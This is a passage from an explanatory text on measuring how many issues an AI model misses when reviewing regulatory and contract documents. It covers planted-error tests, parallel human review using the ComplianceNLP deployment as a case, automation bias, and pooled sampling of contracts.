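Suppose someone who knows the technical file plants ten errors in a copy of it, such as a deleted signature or a changed date. The model reviews the copy and finds eight of them, along with 14 real issues. Its estimated recall is 80%, so the estimated total number of real issues is 14/0.8 = 17.5. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted errors as the marked fish.

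If the review finds eight of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for recall runs from 44% to 97%. Finding 32 of 40 would narrow it to between 64% and 91%. But a file with 40 added errors is no longer much like the original, so it is better to spread the errors over several copies or files.

As with benchmarks, the estimate of recall is too high if real issues are harder to find than the planted ones. The company can reduce this problem by planting mistakes like those that regulators, customers or its own staff have found in past files.

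Planted errors can also test the whole procedure, including the officer. If she works from the model's list for the altered copy, the company learns how often she catches a planted error that the list omits. She should know that some of her files contain planted errors, but not which ones.

The serious risk is that a planted error stays in the final document. In a regulatory filing, the company would then have introduced a false statement itself. Deleting the planted errors afterwards may not be enough. If someone changes the accuracy figure on page 142 as a test, a colleague may "correct" page 31 to match, and that change won't be on the list of errors to remove.

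The company should therefore keep the original untouched, give the altered copy a different name and record every change. The officer should transfer confirmed findings to the original one at a time. Before anyone signs, an ordinary program can compare the final file with the original and list every difference. If the company is testing only the model, software can create the altered copy, run the review and delete the copy without anyone working on it.

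### Running a human review in parallel

A company that already has people reviewing its documents can keep them at work while it tries out a model, then compare the results. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *ComplianceNLP*, did this for four months at a financial institution. Their system reads new regulations and looks for places where the institution's policies fall short. It processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps, of which analysts confirmed 1,127. The existing manual process caught 47 gaps that the system had missed, so Guo and colleagues estimated the system's recall as

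1,127 / (1,127 + 47) = 96.0%.

This test used real work and was much larger than most companies could afford. The 96% is out of the gaps that the system or the analysts found, and it would be an excellent result if those were all the gaps. Guo and colleagues warn that the system and the analysts may miss the same gaps, which makes the true total unknowable.

They also calculated that if the manual process had caught 90% of the gaps, the system's recall would fall only to 95.6%. This assumes that the two processes miss gaps independently, which makes the result look much more secure than it is. The system found 24 gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, and both found about 1,103. Under independence, both would have missed about 47 × 24 / 1,103, or one gap in 9,847 updates. It is hard to believe that both missed only one. If both missed 100, recall would be 88%.

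There is some reason to suspect that the system and the analysts missed some of the same gaps. The system found 91.2% of the most serious class of gaps on a benchmark with a fixed answer key, but its estimated recall for that class in live use was 93.4%. Guo and colleagues think the live figure is higher because real gaps tend to involve more explicit obligations, which are easier to find. The analysts may also have overlooked gaps involving implicit obligations, which would have left those gaps out of the count. About a third of the serious gaps that the system missed on the benchmark involved implicit obligations.

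A later reviewer can expose findings that earlier reviewers all missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of choosing which papers to read in full. All four left out the same 209 records, so the researchers did not check the full text of those papers. GPT-5.4 later selected 13 of the 209, and on a second look the researchers decided that two had been worth reading in full. Nobody checked the full text of the other 196, so there may be more misses among them.

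A parallel review is also informative only if the reviewers have not seen the model's list. Otherwise, automation bias will make their misses resemble the model's, and the model's measured recall will rise because they catch fewer of the findings it missed. In Guo and colleagues' deployment, 34% of analysts at first accepted the system's output without checking it, but this fell to 12% after weekly exercises.

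### Choosing a method

Estimating recall for a single routine contract would usually take more effort than it is worth. A company that reviews many similar contracts can pool them instead. Suppose a model reviews 100 contracts and finds 240 real issues, leaving 300 unflagged clauses in each contract. An expert reads 20 of those clauses from each contract, or 2,000 in total, and finds 4 issues. That suggests 60 missed issues and a recall of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 94%. Pooling is far more informative than sampling one contract, but it estimates the model's average recall, not its recall on any particular contract.

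Planted errors suit frequent checks, because software can repeat the test whenever the company changes its model or prompt. The measured detection rate may be too high, but a sudden fall, such as from 80% to 60%, is a good reason to investigate. A parallel human review is worth paying for when a company first adopts a system for important work. In Guo and colleagues' deployment, running both the model and the manual process cost about 7% more per month than the manual process alone. After the adoption period, the company can have people review a small random share of documents without the model's help.

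For a single high-stakes document such as the technical file, sampling 200 passages means reading about 40 pages, and it gives too wide a range for recall to show whether the file is safe to sign. An independent review by a person is a better use of the money. It finds some of the missed issues and gives a rough capture–recapture estimate, which the officer should treat as a minimum for the number of issues. If that estimate suggests that several serious issues remain, or if one missed issue could stop the product from being sold, an expert should read the whole file.
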